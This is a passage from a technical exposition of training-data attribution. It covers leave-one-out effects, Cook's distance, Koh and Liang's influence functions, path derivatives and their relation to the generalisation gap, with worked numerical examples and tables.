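The path derivative $q_i'(0)$ needs only the original run, but the remaining integral involves a different trained model for every value of $\lambda$. For the 9 in the three-number model, $q_i(\lambda)=72/(3-\lambda)^2$ after long training, and the remaining integral is 4.67, nearly half the removal effect of 10.

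At $\lambda=1$, Litman and Guo's run without $z_i$ also differs slightly in timing from ordinary leave-one-out training, because they keep the factor $1/n$ in front of the weighted loss instead of averaging over $n-1$ examples. Their run follows the same path at $(n-1)/n$ of the usual speed, so with 1,000 examples it stops 0.1% earlier along that path.

### Directions that no output reveals

Some components of the initial output gradient have no effect on any output. For a direction $h$, the quantity $h^\top W_S h$ is the integral of $\|J_S^\top P h\|^2$ over training. If this integral is zero, $J_S^\top P h$ is zero at almost every moment. Since $K_{QS}=J_QJ_S^\top$, the product $\mathsf G_{Q,S}h$ is then zero for every set of query points $Q$. Litman and Guo call these directions the reservoir. In the three-number model, the reservoir contains every pattern of errors that sums to zero,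 so changing the labels 2 and 4 to 3 and 3 does not change the trained model.

This result is of little use for studying the influence of a single example. A one-example change $\delta_i$ lies in the reservoir only if $J_i^\top\delta_i=0$ at the start of training. For a model with one output, that means no weight had any first-order effect on the output at $x_i$. Even then, only the gradient part of the displacement is guaranteed to vanish, because a new input can still change the operator.

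For many networks the reservoir is also empty. As Zhao explains, if the kernel is positive definite, some movement of the weights can correct any pattern of training errors. Amir shows that if the kernel stays positive definite, by a fixed margin, over any interval of the run, the reservoir contains nothing but zero. What remains are directions with a small effect. Amir proves that

$$\|\mathsf G_{Q,S}h\|^2\le h^\top W_S h\int_0^T\|J_Q(t)\|^2dt,$$

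so a direction along which training removes little loss can move the outputs at $Q$ only a little, provided that their Jacobians stay moderate. Such directions do not have to remain invisible. With a fixed kernel, a direction with a small eigenvalue $\kappa$ has $h^\top W_Sh\approx\kappa T$ for a unit vector $h$, as long as $\kappa T$ is much smaller than $n$. Ten times as much training then makes it ten times as large.

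### Exactness when the kernel changes

As Litman and Guo claim, their formula stays exact when the kernel changes. In the $w^x$ example, the kernel quadruples and the operator still gives the correct final output for its own run.

The displacement contains the operator for $S^{(i)}$, which we can compute only after training on $S^{(i)}$. Litman and Guo acknowledge in an appendix that this "would require retraining for every $i$". After retraining, one can subtract one final output from the other, and that difference is exact for any model and any training method. Influence functions are approximate because they are meant to avoid the second run, so the integral's exactness is an advantage over them only if the second run is available anyway.

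What the operator form does add is a way to take the displacement apart. We can divide the integral into periods of training and see when the two runs separate. For the exchange of 9 for 6, the displacement at time $t$ is $-(1-e^{-t})$, so half of it has built up by $t=0.69$. The split also gives a bound on the displacement:

$$|\Delta_i|\le\|\mathsf G_{i,S}^{(i)}\|\,\|\delta_i\|+\|\mathsf G_{i,S}-\mathsf G_{i,S^{(i)}}\|\,\|g_{S^{(i)}}(0)\|.$$

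Litman and Guo say that this turns uniform stability bounds into quantities one can compute for a specific run. One can compute the term with $\delta_i$ given the replacement example, but the other term still requires the second run. The bound can also be loose. In the linear regression example it is 4.4, while the actual displacement has size 1.2.

Their main experiment with a changing kernel tests a different result. For squared error, they prove that the movement of the training outputs during a run determines the movement of the test outputs through a fixed matrix built from that run's operators. In the network they tested, the kernel's distance from its initial value peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size and ended at 2.4 times that size. The predicted and actual test movements had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. This supports the description of a single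 run, but it does not test the displacement between two runs, because they replaced no training example. The error is also larger than one would expect from an exact formula, probably in part because of finite training steps and numerical approximations.

The operator form is exact only for gradient flow, which the averaged identity does not assume. With finite steps, the outputs only approximately follow the differential equation. If $\beta_Q$ limits how fast the Jacobian at the query points can change with the weights, Litman and Guo bound the resulting error by $\beta_Q/2$ times the sum of the squared step lengths. For plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and gradient norms of at most $L$, this is at most $\beta_Q\eta TL^2/2$, so halving the step size at fixed $T$ halves the bound.

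Many practical optimisers also depart from gradient flow by rescaling the gradient by a matrix $M(t)$, which both papers cover by replacing the kernel $J_SJ_S^\top$ with $J_SM(t)J_S^\top$. Amir notes that momentum and explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, would require further terms. AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, uses rescaling and momentum and also shrinks the weights at every step, so the displacement formula for a model trained with it would need those terms.

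## The classical influence function of Cook and of Koh and Liang

The displacement formula requires a second training run for every example. In linear regression, a few quantities from the original fit give the exact effect of removing any example, so we don't need to retrain. The classical influence function extends this calculation to other models, where it is only approximate.

### Removal in linear regression

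Let the model be $f(w,x)=x^\top w$ with $p$ weights, and let the inputs $x_i$ be the rows of a matrix $X$. If the inputs vary in all $p$ directions, least squares has the single solution $w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$. The leverage of example $i$ is

$$h_i=x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i.$$

Raising the label $y_i$ by 1 raises the model's output at $x_i$ by the leverage $h_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. For a fixed kernel, the fraction of a label change that appears in the output at the same point approaches $h_i$ as training continues. The leverages add up to $p$, so they average $p/n$.

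CMU's *Lecture 20* (2015), from a course on regression, notes that leverage depends only on the inputs, not on the labels. An input has high leverage if it is far from the average, especially in a direction in which the other inputs vary little.

To find the effect of removal, let $e_i=x_i^\top w-y_i$ be the original error on example $i$, which statisticians call the residual (usually with the opposite sign). Remove the example, refit, and call the new output at its input $v'$. Now put the example back, but with the label $v'$. The refitted model has no error on it, so the fit stays where it is. Changing the label from $v'$ to $y_i$ restores the original training set and moves the output by $h_i(y_i-v')$. The original output is therefore $v'+h_i(y_i-v')$, and subtracting $y_i$ gives $e_i=(1-h_i)(v'-y_i)$. The error after removal is

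$$v'-y_i=\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Fitting the model $wx$ to the examples $(1,1)$ and $(2,6)$ gives a slope of 2.6. The second example has leverage $4/5$ and error $-0.8$, so the formula gives an error of $-4$ after removal. Refitting to the first example alone confirms this, since the slope falls to 1 and the model outputs 2 where the label is 6.

An example with high leverage pulls the fit towards its own label, so it can have a large effect even when its residual is small. When $h_i=1$, the model fits the label exactly, whatever its value, and the formula becomes $0/0$.

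*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) averages the effect of removing one fixed example over random Gaussian training sets. For squared error, removal raises the loss on that example by approximately $2\varepsilon^2\bar h/(n-p)$ on average, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance of its label from the true regression line and $\bar h$ measures how unusual its input is for the distribution. Because the two factors multiply, the same label error has a larger effect when the input is more unusual.

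### Cook's distance

Cook wanted one number for an example's effect on the whole fit. Analysts already looked at the studentised residual $t_i=e_i/(s\sqrt{1-h_i})$, where $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance, and at the variance of each residual, which depends on the leverage. It was unclear how to weigh one against the other. Cook's distance combines them:

$$D_i=\frac{(w_{-i}-w)^\top X^\top X\,(w_{-i}-w)}{p\,s^2}=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

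where $w_{-i}$ is the solution without example $i$. The numerator of the first fraction is the sum of the squared changes in the model's output over all training inputs. The second form requires no refitting.

Cook illustrates the problem with four hypothetical data points. The table shows them for $s=1$ and three weights, with the error each point would have after it is removed.

| Leverage | Residual | Studentised residual | Error after removal | Cook's distance |
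|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2.12 | 3.00 | 4.24 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4.50 | 5.20 | 6.00 | 3 |

The residuals differ by a factor of 14, but each point has the same effect on the fit as a whole. With 27 observations, removing any one of them would move the estimated weights to the edge of their 95% confidence region. Cook suggests that in an uncomplicated analysis, removing any one point should leave the estimate well inside the 10% confidence region.

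In a regression of employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, Cook's distance, which combines residual and leverage, is largest for 1951, at 0.61. It is 0.47 for 1962, which has the highest leverage, and 0.23 for 1956, which has the largest studentised residual. Checking only the years with the largest residual and the highest leverage would have missed 1951, which Cook notes was the first full year of the Korean War.

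Cook's distance measures an example's effect on the outputs at all training inputs, while the generalisation gap involves only its effect on its own output. The two are closely related in linear regression, where Cook shows that removing example $i$ changes the prediction at $x_i$ at least as much as it changes any other, if we measure each change relative to that prediction's standard error. An example with a negligible effect on its own output, in these units, therefore has a negligible effect on every other prediction.

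### The general formula

For other models there is usually no closed form for the retrained weights, but we can still calculate how they start to move as we reduce an example's weight. Koh and Liang credit the result to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Multiply the loss on $z_i$ by $1-\lambda$, and let $w(\lambda)$ minimise the resulting training loss, $L_S(w)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\ell(w,z_i)$. The gradient is zero at a minimum:

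$$\nabla L_S(w(\lambda))-\frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla\ell(w(\lambda),z_i)=0.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this equation describes the original model only if training reached a minimum, so that $w(0)=w_T$. Assuming that it did, and that the loss has second derivatives, we differentiate with respect to $\lambda$ and set $\lambda=0$. With $g_i=\nabla\ell(w_T,z_i)$ and the Hessian $H$ at the final weights, this gives

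$$H\,w'(0)=\frac1n\,g_i,\qquad w'(0)=\frac1n\,H^{-1}g_i.$$

Solving for $w'(0)$ requires an invertible Hessian. By the implicit function theorem, invertibility also guarantees that for small $\lambda$ there is exactly one solution near $w_T$ and that it varies smoothly with $\lambda$. If the loss has several minima, however, a new training run could reach a different one. Koh and Liang rule this out by assuming a strictly convex training loss, which has at most one minimum.

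Removal means $\lambda=1$, so we extend the derivative along a straight line, which is accurate only if the change is small. A second linear approximation converts the change in weights into a change in loss. For a query example $q$, the estimated effect of removing $i$ is

$$\mathcal I_{qi}=\frac1n\,g_q^\top H^{-1}g_i.$$

This is the endpoint influence function, and setting $q=i$ gives the self-influence. For the 9 in the three-number model, $g_i=-4$, $H=1$ and $n=3$, so the rate is $16/3$, as before.

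The inverse Hessian accounts for the curvature of the loss on the other examples. Moving the weights along a direction of low curvature raises that loss only slightly, so removing an example whose gradient points that way changes the weights a lot. Koh and Liang tested the score without the inverse Hessian, using logistic regression on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 counts as helpful for recognising a test 7 under this simplified score, although many are actually harmful.

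Koh and Liang also give a version for replacement, which moves weight from $z_i$ to a new example $z_i'$. The estimated change in the model's weights is $\frac1nH^{-1}(g_i-g_i')$, where $g_i'$ is the gradient on the new example. They point out that the two examples need not be similar, because the weight moves gradually from one to the other. In linear regression, the estimate is exact if only the label changes, since the Hessian depends only on the inputs, but it is not exact if the input changes. If we replace $(2,6)$ with $(1,3)$ in the two-example model, the formula predicts that the output at $x=2$ will fall by 0.48, but it falls by 1.2.

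### What the linear approximation costs

Linear regression satisfies every assumption except that the change is small, so it isolates the error from extrapolating to $\lambda=1$. When example $i$ has weight $1-\lambda$, the model's error on it is

$$\frac{e_i}{1-\lambda h_i}=e_i\,(1+\lambda h_i+\lambda^2h_i^2+\cdots).$$

The influence function keeps the first two terms, so its estimate for removal is $e_i(1+h_i)$ instead of $e_i/(1-h_i)$. The table compares the two, along with the resulting estimates for half the squared error.

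| Leverage | Error after removal | First-order estimate | Rise in loss | Influence estimate | Newton-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1.0101e$ | $1.01e$ | $0.01015e^2$ | $0.01e^2$ | $0.0101e^2$ |
| 0.1 | $1.11e$ | $1.1e$ | $0.117e^2$ | $0.1e^2$ | $0.111e^2$ |
| 0.5 | $2e$ | $1.5e$ | $1.5e^2$ | $0.5e^2$ | $e^2$ |
| 0.9 | $10e$ | $1.9e$ | $49.5e^2$ | $0.9e^2$ | $9e^2$ |

At a leverage of 0.9, the true error after removal is five times the estimate, and the true rise in loss is 55 times its estimate. The loss estimate is worse because it also treats the loss as linear.

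The last column shows the Newton step, an improvement that Dorseuil and colleagues analyse. The step minimises a quadratic approximation of the training loss on the remaining $n-1$ examples, so it uses the Hessian of that loss instead of the Hessian over all $n$ examples. In linear regression the loss is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained weights. The remaining errors in the column come entirely from linearising the loss afterwards, so evaluating the loss at the new weights would remove them.

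How much this matters depends on the number of examples per weight. In the earlier regression of pure noise on 20 Gaussian inputs, with squared error as the loss, the average leverage is 0.02 with 1,000 examples, and the influence function estimates an average removal effect of 0.0391, close to the true 0.0404. With 23 examples, the average leverage is 0.87, and the estimate is 0.21 while the true value is 20.87. With 18 examples, the model fits every label exactly, so every gradient $g_i$ is zero. The Hessian is also singular, and any adjustment that makes it invertible gives an estimate of zero for every example, although the true average removal effect is 9.5.

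### Applying the formula to larger models

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, too many to compute and invert. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix. The influence formula needs only the vector $s_q=H^{-1}g_q$, and automatic differentiation can multiply the Hessian of a single example's loss by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

They use these products in two ways to find $s_q$. The first, conjugate gradients, iteratively minimises $\frac12s^\top Hs-g_q^\top s$, whose minimum is at $s_q$. Each iteration goes through the whole training set. The second needs less computation. It starts from $r=g_q$ and repeatedly replaces $r$ with $g_q+r-H_jr$, where $H_j$ is the Hessian for one randomly chosen example. If $r$ stops changing on average, then $Hr=g_q$, the equation that defines $s_q$. This method requires first scaling the loss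 so that its curvature is at most 1, and averaging over several repetitions reduces the noise.

Once $s_q$ is known, its product with each training example's gradient gives that example's influence on the query, so tracing one prediction back to the training data takes little computation. Self-influences cannot share a single $s_q$, because each example is its own query and needs its own $s_i$.

The other obstacle is that a network's Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues. Koh and Liang therefore replace $H$ with $H+\rho I$ for a small positive $\rho$, which is called damping. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the formula then multiplies by $1/(\kappa+\rho)$ instead of $1/\kappa$. With $\rho=0.01$, this factor barely changes for a curvature of 1, but it falls from 1,000 to 91 for a curvature of 0.001. For a curvature of $-0.005$ it changes from $-200$ to $+200$, so damping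 can reverse the sign of a direction's contribution.

Damping also changes what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{\rho}{2}\|w-w_T\|^2$ to the loss used for retraining. The estimate then describes a model penalised for moving away from the original final weights $w_T$, whereas ordinary retraining has no such penalty.

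If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the average gradient is not zero. Koh and Liang show that, to first order, a Newton step taken after reweighting an example then has two parts: a continuation of the unfinished training, which is the same for every example, and the influence estimate. The influence formula leaves out the shared part, so it can still compare examples.

### Koh and Liang's experiments

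Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the results of retraining for three kinds of model. In each case they chose a test image that the model had misclassified, selected the training examples with the largest estimated influence on the loss on that image, and removed them one at a time.

The most favourable case was logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, with 7,840 weights and a penalty that made the loss strictly convex. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes for the 500 examples with the largest estimates. The random method also worked well with ten repetitions of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there are training images.

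They also trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the digit images. It had not converged after 500,000 steps. Another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they used damping with $\rho=0.01$. For the 100 examples with the largest estimates, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

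This is a good result for a model that violates the assumptions, but Koh and Liang did not retrain from the beginning. They started each retraining run from the final weights and continued for 30,000 steps. A formula based on small movements around those weights is more likely to be accurate for these runs than for new runs from $w_0$, which the identity for the generalisation gap requires. Correlation is also unaffected by errors of overall scale, so estimates that are all five times too small could still have a correlation of 1.

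The third model was a linear support vector machine for telling 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss falls in a straight line until an example is classified with enough margin, and is zero after that. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to it, and the formula greatly overestimated the effects of removal. Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but calculated influence with a smoothed version of the loss. The predicted effects then had a correlation of 0.95 with those found by retraining under the original loss, and 0.91 with a hundred times as much smoothing.

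All three comparisons measured effects on a test image. Koh and Liang used self-influence, the effect on the removed example itself, in an experiment on spam detection. They flipped the labels of 10% of 4,147 training emails and simulated a person checking emails in order of estimated self-influence. Checking in this order recovered accuracy faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first, or checking at random. The result shows that the ranking is useful for finding wrong labels, but gives little evidence about whether the estimated sizes are right.

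Koh and Liang also tested practical uses of the formula. For a model predicting whether patients would be readmitted to hospital, they left only four young children in the training set, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then made errors on many children in the test set. For one of these errors, each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. In another experiment, they used derivatives of influence to choose tiny changes to the training images of an image classifier in which only the last layer was trained. For each of 591 test images separately, they tried to reverse the prediction by imperceptibly altering one of the 1,800 training images and retraining, and they succeeded for 335.

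Later tests on deep networks often found much poorer agreement with retraining, but the formula remains in use. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) evaluate approximations of it on language models in *Under the Influence*, while noting that neural networks usually violate its assumptions.

### What "linearised at the endpoint" means

The endpoint influence function uses the gradients $g_q$ and $g_i$ and the Hessian $H$, all calculated at the final weights $w_T$. The starting weights, the length of training, the step sizes and the order of the batches do not appear in it. Two runs on the same data that end at the same weights therefore get the same influence estimates, even if retraining each without an example would lead to different weights.

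This omission does not matter when the loss is strictly convex and training runs to completion, because the loss then has a single minimum, whether or not the example is included, and training reaches it from any starting point. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the course of training can determine which one the retrained model reaches.

"Linearised" refers to the straight-line extrapolation to full removal. The path derivative isn't restricted to the final weights, but it still needs this extrapolation. In a linear regression trained to convergence, the path derivative equals the endpoint formula, so it is equally inaccurate for examples with high leverage.

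## The path derivative: influence from a single run

The endpoint formula estimates how the minimum of the training loss moves when we reduce an example's weight. If training stopped before reaching a minimum, we can instead calculate how the same change alters the training run. This is the path derivative, and computing it requires only the original run. Litman and Guo derive it for gradient flow in two equivalent forms, one that runs forward through training and one that runs backward.

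### Following a small change through training

Multiply the loss on example $j$ by $1-\lambda$ throughout training, and start from the same weights $w_0$. The weights $w^\lambda(t)$ then obey

$$\frac{dw^\lambda}{dt}=-\nabla L_S(w^\lambda)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\nabla\ell(w^\lambda,z_j).$$

Let $v_j(t)$ be the derivative of $w^\lambda(t)$ with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda=0$. Differentiating both sides gives the forward equation,

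$$\frac{dv_j}{dt}=-H(t)\,v_j+\frac1n\,g_j(t),\qquad v_j(0)=0.$$

Here $H(t)$ is the Hessian and $g_j(t)$ the gradient of the loss on example $j$, both evaluated at the original run's weights at time $t$. The $g_j$ term accounts for the part of example $j$'s contribution that the reweighted run lacks at that moment. The $H$ term accounts for how later training changes the difference that has already built up, shrinking it along directions of positive curvature and enlarging it along directions of negative curvature. At the end of training, the loss on example $i$ changes at the rate $g_i(T)^\top v_j(T)$ with respect to the reweighting.

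Because the equation contains the full Hessian, it accounts for changes in the kernel. In the earlier model with output $w^x$, the transfer operator from the original run overestimated the effect of a small label change by a third. For a label change, the last term of the forward equation becomes $2w$, and the Hessian is $6w^2-8$, which is negative at the start, where $w=1$, and 16 at the end, where $w=2$. After long training the solution tends to $4/16$, so raising the label by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.0025, which matches the result of retraining.

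The calculation is older than Litman and Guo's theorem. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived a version for minibatch training. A step that leaves out example $j$ changes the weights by the step size times $g_j/b$, and each later step multiplies this difference by $I-\eta H$, using the Hessian of that step's batch. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the continuous equation, apart from the factor $1/n$. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) writes its solution with a transition matrix $\Phi(T,t)$, which carries a change in the weights at time $t$ forward to time $T$:

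$$v_j(T)=\frac1n\int_0^T\Phi(T,t)\,g_j(t)\,dt.$$

Litman and Guo allow any combination of changes to the example weights and any smooth function of the outputs, and they connect the result to the generalisation gap.

The path derivative can have the opposite sign to the endpoint formula. One example is the three-number model with values 2, 4 and 9, trained from $w=0$ and stopped at $T=0.69$, when the output is 2.5. The error on the value 2 is 0.5, and the endpoint formula predicts that reducing this example's weight will raise its loss at a rate of 0.083. The actual rate is $-0.039$, so the loss falls. This happens because the output is below 2 for about three quarters of the run, and during that time the example helps pull it up. With less weight on the example, the output rises more slowly and ends closer to 2.

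This effect has more to do with the speed of training than with the content of the example. We can remove it by sharing the lost weight equally among the other examples, which keeps the total at $n$. The rate for the value 2 then becomes $+0.375$. Litman and Guo call this change "mass-preserving". They also show that it is the average direction of the weight changes in cross-validation, whatever the size of the held-out groups, so leave-one-out and tenfold cross-validation have the same first-order term.

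### The backward equation and the self-influence matrix

Each solution of the forward equation gives the effect of one example on the loss at every point. To find the effect of every example on the loss at one point $i$, we can solve a different equation backward from the end of training:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=H(t)\,p_i,\qquad p_i(T)=g_i(T).$$

The vector $p_i(t)$ measures how a small change in the weights at time $t$ would affect the final loss on example $i$ if training then continued as usual. By the product rule,

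$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(p_i^\top v_j\big)=p_i^\top Hv_j-p_i^\top Hv_j+\frac1n\,p_i^\top g_j=\frac1n\,p_i^\top g_j.$$

The Hessian terms cancel. The product $p_i^\top v_j$ starts at zero, because $v_j(0)=0$, and ends at the rate we want. Integrating over the run therefore gives

$$\mathsf J_{ij}=g_i(T)^\top v_j(T)=\frac1n\int_0^T p_i(t)^\top g_j(t)\,dt.$$

Litman and Guo call the table of these rates the self-influence matrix. Its diagonal entries are the self-influences. The matrix is unrelated to the Jacobian $J_i$. For the three-number model after long training, the matrix is as follows.

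| | Reduce weight of 2 | Reduce weight of 4 | Reduce weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Loss on 4 | 1 | 1/3 | −4/3 |
| Loss on 9 | −4 | −4/3 | 16/3 |

A forward solution gives one column of the matrix and a backward solution gives one row, so the backward form suits tracing a single prediction to its training data. Hara and colleagues store the weights, step size and batch at every training step, then go through the steps in reverse. Like Koh and Liang, they need only Hessian-vector products.

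$p_i$ shrinks along directions of positive curvature and grows along directions of negative curvature as we go back through training. It can become too large for a computer to represent. *MathaMAGICal* reports that the corresponding quantity in its method overflows over a full run because nothing normalises it. The scores describe only the run they come from, so the examples may rank differently with another random seed.

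### The classical formula as a limiting case

Suppose that the Hessian and the gradients keep their final values throughout the run. The transition matrix is then $e^{-H(T-t)}$, and if $H$ is invertible, the integral becomes

$$\mathsf J_{ij}=\frac1n\,g_i^\top H^{-1}\big(I-e^{-HT}\big)g_j.$$

If every curvature is positive, the exponential vanishes as $T$ grows, and what remains is the endpoint influence function.

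Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the same expression for minibatch training, with the step size times the number of steps in place of $T$. They use it to explain why damping works. Along a direction with curvature $\kappa$, the factor in the expression is $(1-e^{-\kappa T})/\kappa$. This is close to $1/\kappa$ when the curvature is high, but close to $T$ when it is low, because a short run cannot move far along a nearly flat direction. Damping with $\rho=1/T$ has a similar effect, as the table shows for $T=10$.

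| Curvature $\kappa$ | Finite training | Endpoint, no damping | Endpoint, damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 10 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.05 | 13.0 | −20 | 20 |

Practitioners usually choose the damping by trial and error, but here the length of training determines it. The approximation is worse for negative curvature. At $\kappa=-0.1$ the damped factor is undefined, while the factor for finite training is 17.

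In a real run the Hessian and the gradients change, but they settle down if the weights converge. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this to prove a result for gradient flow without assuming that the loss is convex. They require that the weights approach a local minimum quickly enough for their distance from it to have a finite integral over time, and that the gradient of the reweighted example has no component along directions in which the training loss is flat at the minimum. The solution $v_j$ then tends to the inverse-Hessian formula, restricted to the directions with non-zero curvature, plus a component along the flat directions. That component can depend on the whole course of training, not just the final weights.

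If the gradient has a component along a flat direction, nothing pulls the two runs back together in that direction, so their difference keeps growing with $T$. At a saddle point, where some curvature is negative, the difference can grow exponentially. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the convergence on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the correlation between the path-based and endpoint predictions reached about 0.9, and it was higher for smaller step sizes. The component missing from the endpoint formula mattered little in this case, because the quantities they measured hardly changed with movement along the flat directions.

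The theorem justifies the classical formula for deep networks better than the usual argument, which assumes a single minimum. However, it covers only runs that have nearly converged, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that influence functions may work poorly on models that have not converged.

### Estimating a mean from ten labels

We can compare all these quantities with the true gap in a small example. A model outputs the same number $w$ for every input. We train it on $n=10$ independent labels with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, using half the squared error as the loss and running gradient flow from $w=0$ for time $T$. The trained output is $w=a\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average label and $a=1-e^{-T}$.

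The expected gap is the expected difference between $\tfrac12(w-y')^2$ for a new label $y'$ and $\tfrac12(w-y_i)^2$ for a training label. The squared terms cancel in expectation, which leaves the covariance between the output and a training label:

$$\mathbb E[\gamma(S)]=\operatorname{Cov}(w,y_i)=\frac an=\frac{1-e^{-T}}{n}.$$

The gap is 0.063 at $T=1$ and approaches 0.100 as training converges.

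For the path derivative, we reduce the weight of label $i$ and keep the total weight fixed. Let $m_i$ be the mean of the other nine labels. The gradient on label $i$ is $w-y_i$, and the average gradient on the others is $w-m_i$. The driving term in the forward equation is their difference divided by $n$, so $w$ cancels and the term stays constant during training. Since $H=1$, the output changes at the rate

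$$v_i(T)=\frac an\,(m_i-y_i).$$

The loss on label $i$ changes at $(w-y_i)$ times this rate. The output $w$ has the same covariance with $m_i$ as with $y_i$, so it contributes nothing to the expectation, and $\mathbb E[(w-y_i)(m_i-y_i)]=1$. The expected path derivative is therefore $a/n$, which is exactly the gap. The endpoint formula assumes that training has converged, so it lacks the factor $a$ and gives 0.100 at any time.

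| Average effect | $T=1$ | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected generalisation gap | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| Path derivative, total weight fixed | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| Endpoint formula, total weight fixed | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Actual removal | 0.065 | 0.106 |
| Path derivative, other weights unchanged, $\mu=0$ | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Path derivative, other weights unchanged, $\mu=3$ | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Removing example $i$ changes the output by exactly $v_i$ in this model, so the resulting change in loss differs from the path derivative only by the quadratic term $\tfrac12v_i^2$. This term averages $a^2/180$, or 0.0056 at convergence, which is also the increase in risk from training on nine labels instead of ten. The first-order term is therefore the gap in this model, but not in general. In the earlier regression of pure noise with 23 examples, the first-order estimate was 0.21, while the gap was 10.87.

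The last two rows show why the total weight matters. If the other weights stay unchanged, training slows down slightly, and the effect of this depends on how far the output still has to move. Adding 3 to every label doesn't change the gap but triples this estimate at $T=1$.

The estimate can be misleading for a particular training set even when the average is right. For a given set of ten labels, the path derivative with total weight fixed averages $a/n$ times the sample variance of the labels. A training set with widely spread labels therefore has a high estimate, but it also has a high training loss, which makes its realised gap small. If the labels are normally distributed, the correlation between the estimate and the realised gap is $-0.95$ at convergence.

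### A linearisation around the run

In an introductory passage, Litman and Guo describe the centred trace of the self-influence matrix as "an unbiased estimate of the population-risk gap". This is true in the mean example but cannot hold in general. The path derivative is still a linear approximation in $\lambda$, taken around the original run instead of the final weights. It omits the remainder in the earlier Taylor formula for the effect of removal, which need not average to zero. The gap also equals the average effect of replacing an example, not of removing one.

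The remainder can be almost the entire effect. Suppose the model has a separate weight for each possible input, all starting at zero, and each label is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. No input occurs twice, so the model can only memorise. When example $i$ has weight $1-\lambda$, its final loss is $\tfrac12e^{-2(1-\lambda)T/n}$. The loss on a new example is always $\tfrac12$, and the gap equals the effect of removal. The next table compares this effect with the two estimates.

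| Training time $T/n$ | Generalisation gap | Path derivative | Endpoint formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.184 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |

The path derivative is much better than the endpoint formula early in training, but it falls towards zero as memorisation becomes complete. At $T/n=5$, the model has time to learn a label almost perfectly even at half weight, so halving the weight raises the loss only to 0.003. The loss rises steeply only when the weight is close to zero, and a derivative at full weight does not capture this rise. A small path derivative is therefore not evidence against memorisation.

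Hara and colleagues bound the linearisation error for one pass through the data, in which each example appears in a single step. Their bound that does not assume convexity is proportional to how fast the Hessian can change with the weights, and it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. For a quadratic loss this bound is zero, so the estimated change in the weights is exact. With repeated passes the estimate is no longer exact, even for a quadratic loss, because leaving out an example also changes the curvature in later steps. Their other bound, for strongly convex losses, is always at least as large as the estimate itself, so it cannot show that the estimate is better than a guess of zero.

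Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error in estimating the effect of removing data from a single training step, and found that it grows with the learning rate and the number of steps that follow. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with AdamW, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.21 to 0.79 with a formula adapted to AdamW, and from 0.08 to 0.72 with the formula for plain gradient steps.

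### The trace and the number of solutions

"Centred" has a precise meaning in Litman and Guo's paper. Their estimate of the population risk adds the following correction to the training loss:

$$\frac1{n-1}\operatorname{tr}(\mathsf J C_n)=\frac1{n-1}\Big(\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J-\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\mathsf J_{ij}\Big),\qquad C_n=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top.$$

This is the average path derivative with total weight fixed. A later corollary also uses the name "centered trace estimator", but its formula is $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J$, the average with the other weights unchanged. At $T=1$ in the mean example, the centred formula gives 0.063 in expectation, while $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\mathsf J$ gives 0.058 or 0.180 depending on the mean of the labels. When the training loss reaches a minimum and both losses are the same, the entries of $\mathsf J$ sum to zero, and the two formulas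 differ only in dividing by $n-1$ or $n$. Before convergence, the centred formula is the right one.

In Litman and Guo's theorem, the backward equation starts from the gradient on example $i$ at the end of training, so each example has its own $p_i$. One solution therefore gives one row of the matrix, and the whole matrix takes $n$ solutions, although they write that "a single backward sensitivity solve produces every entry".

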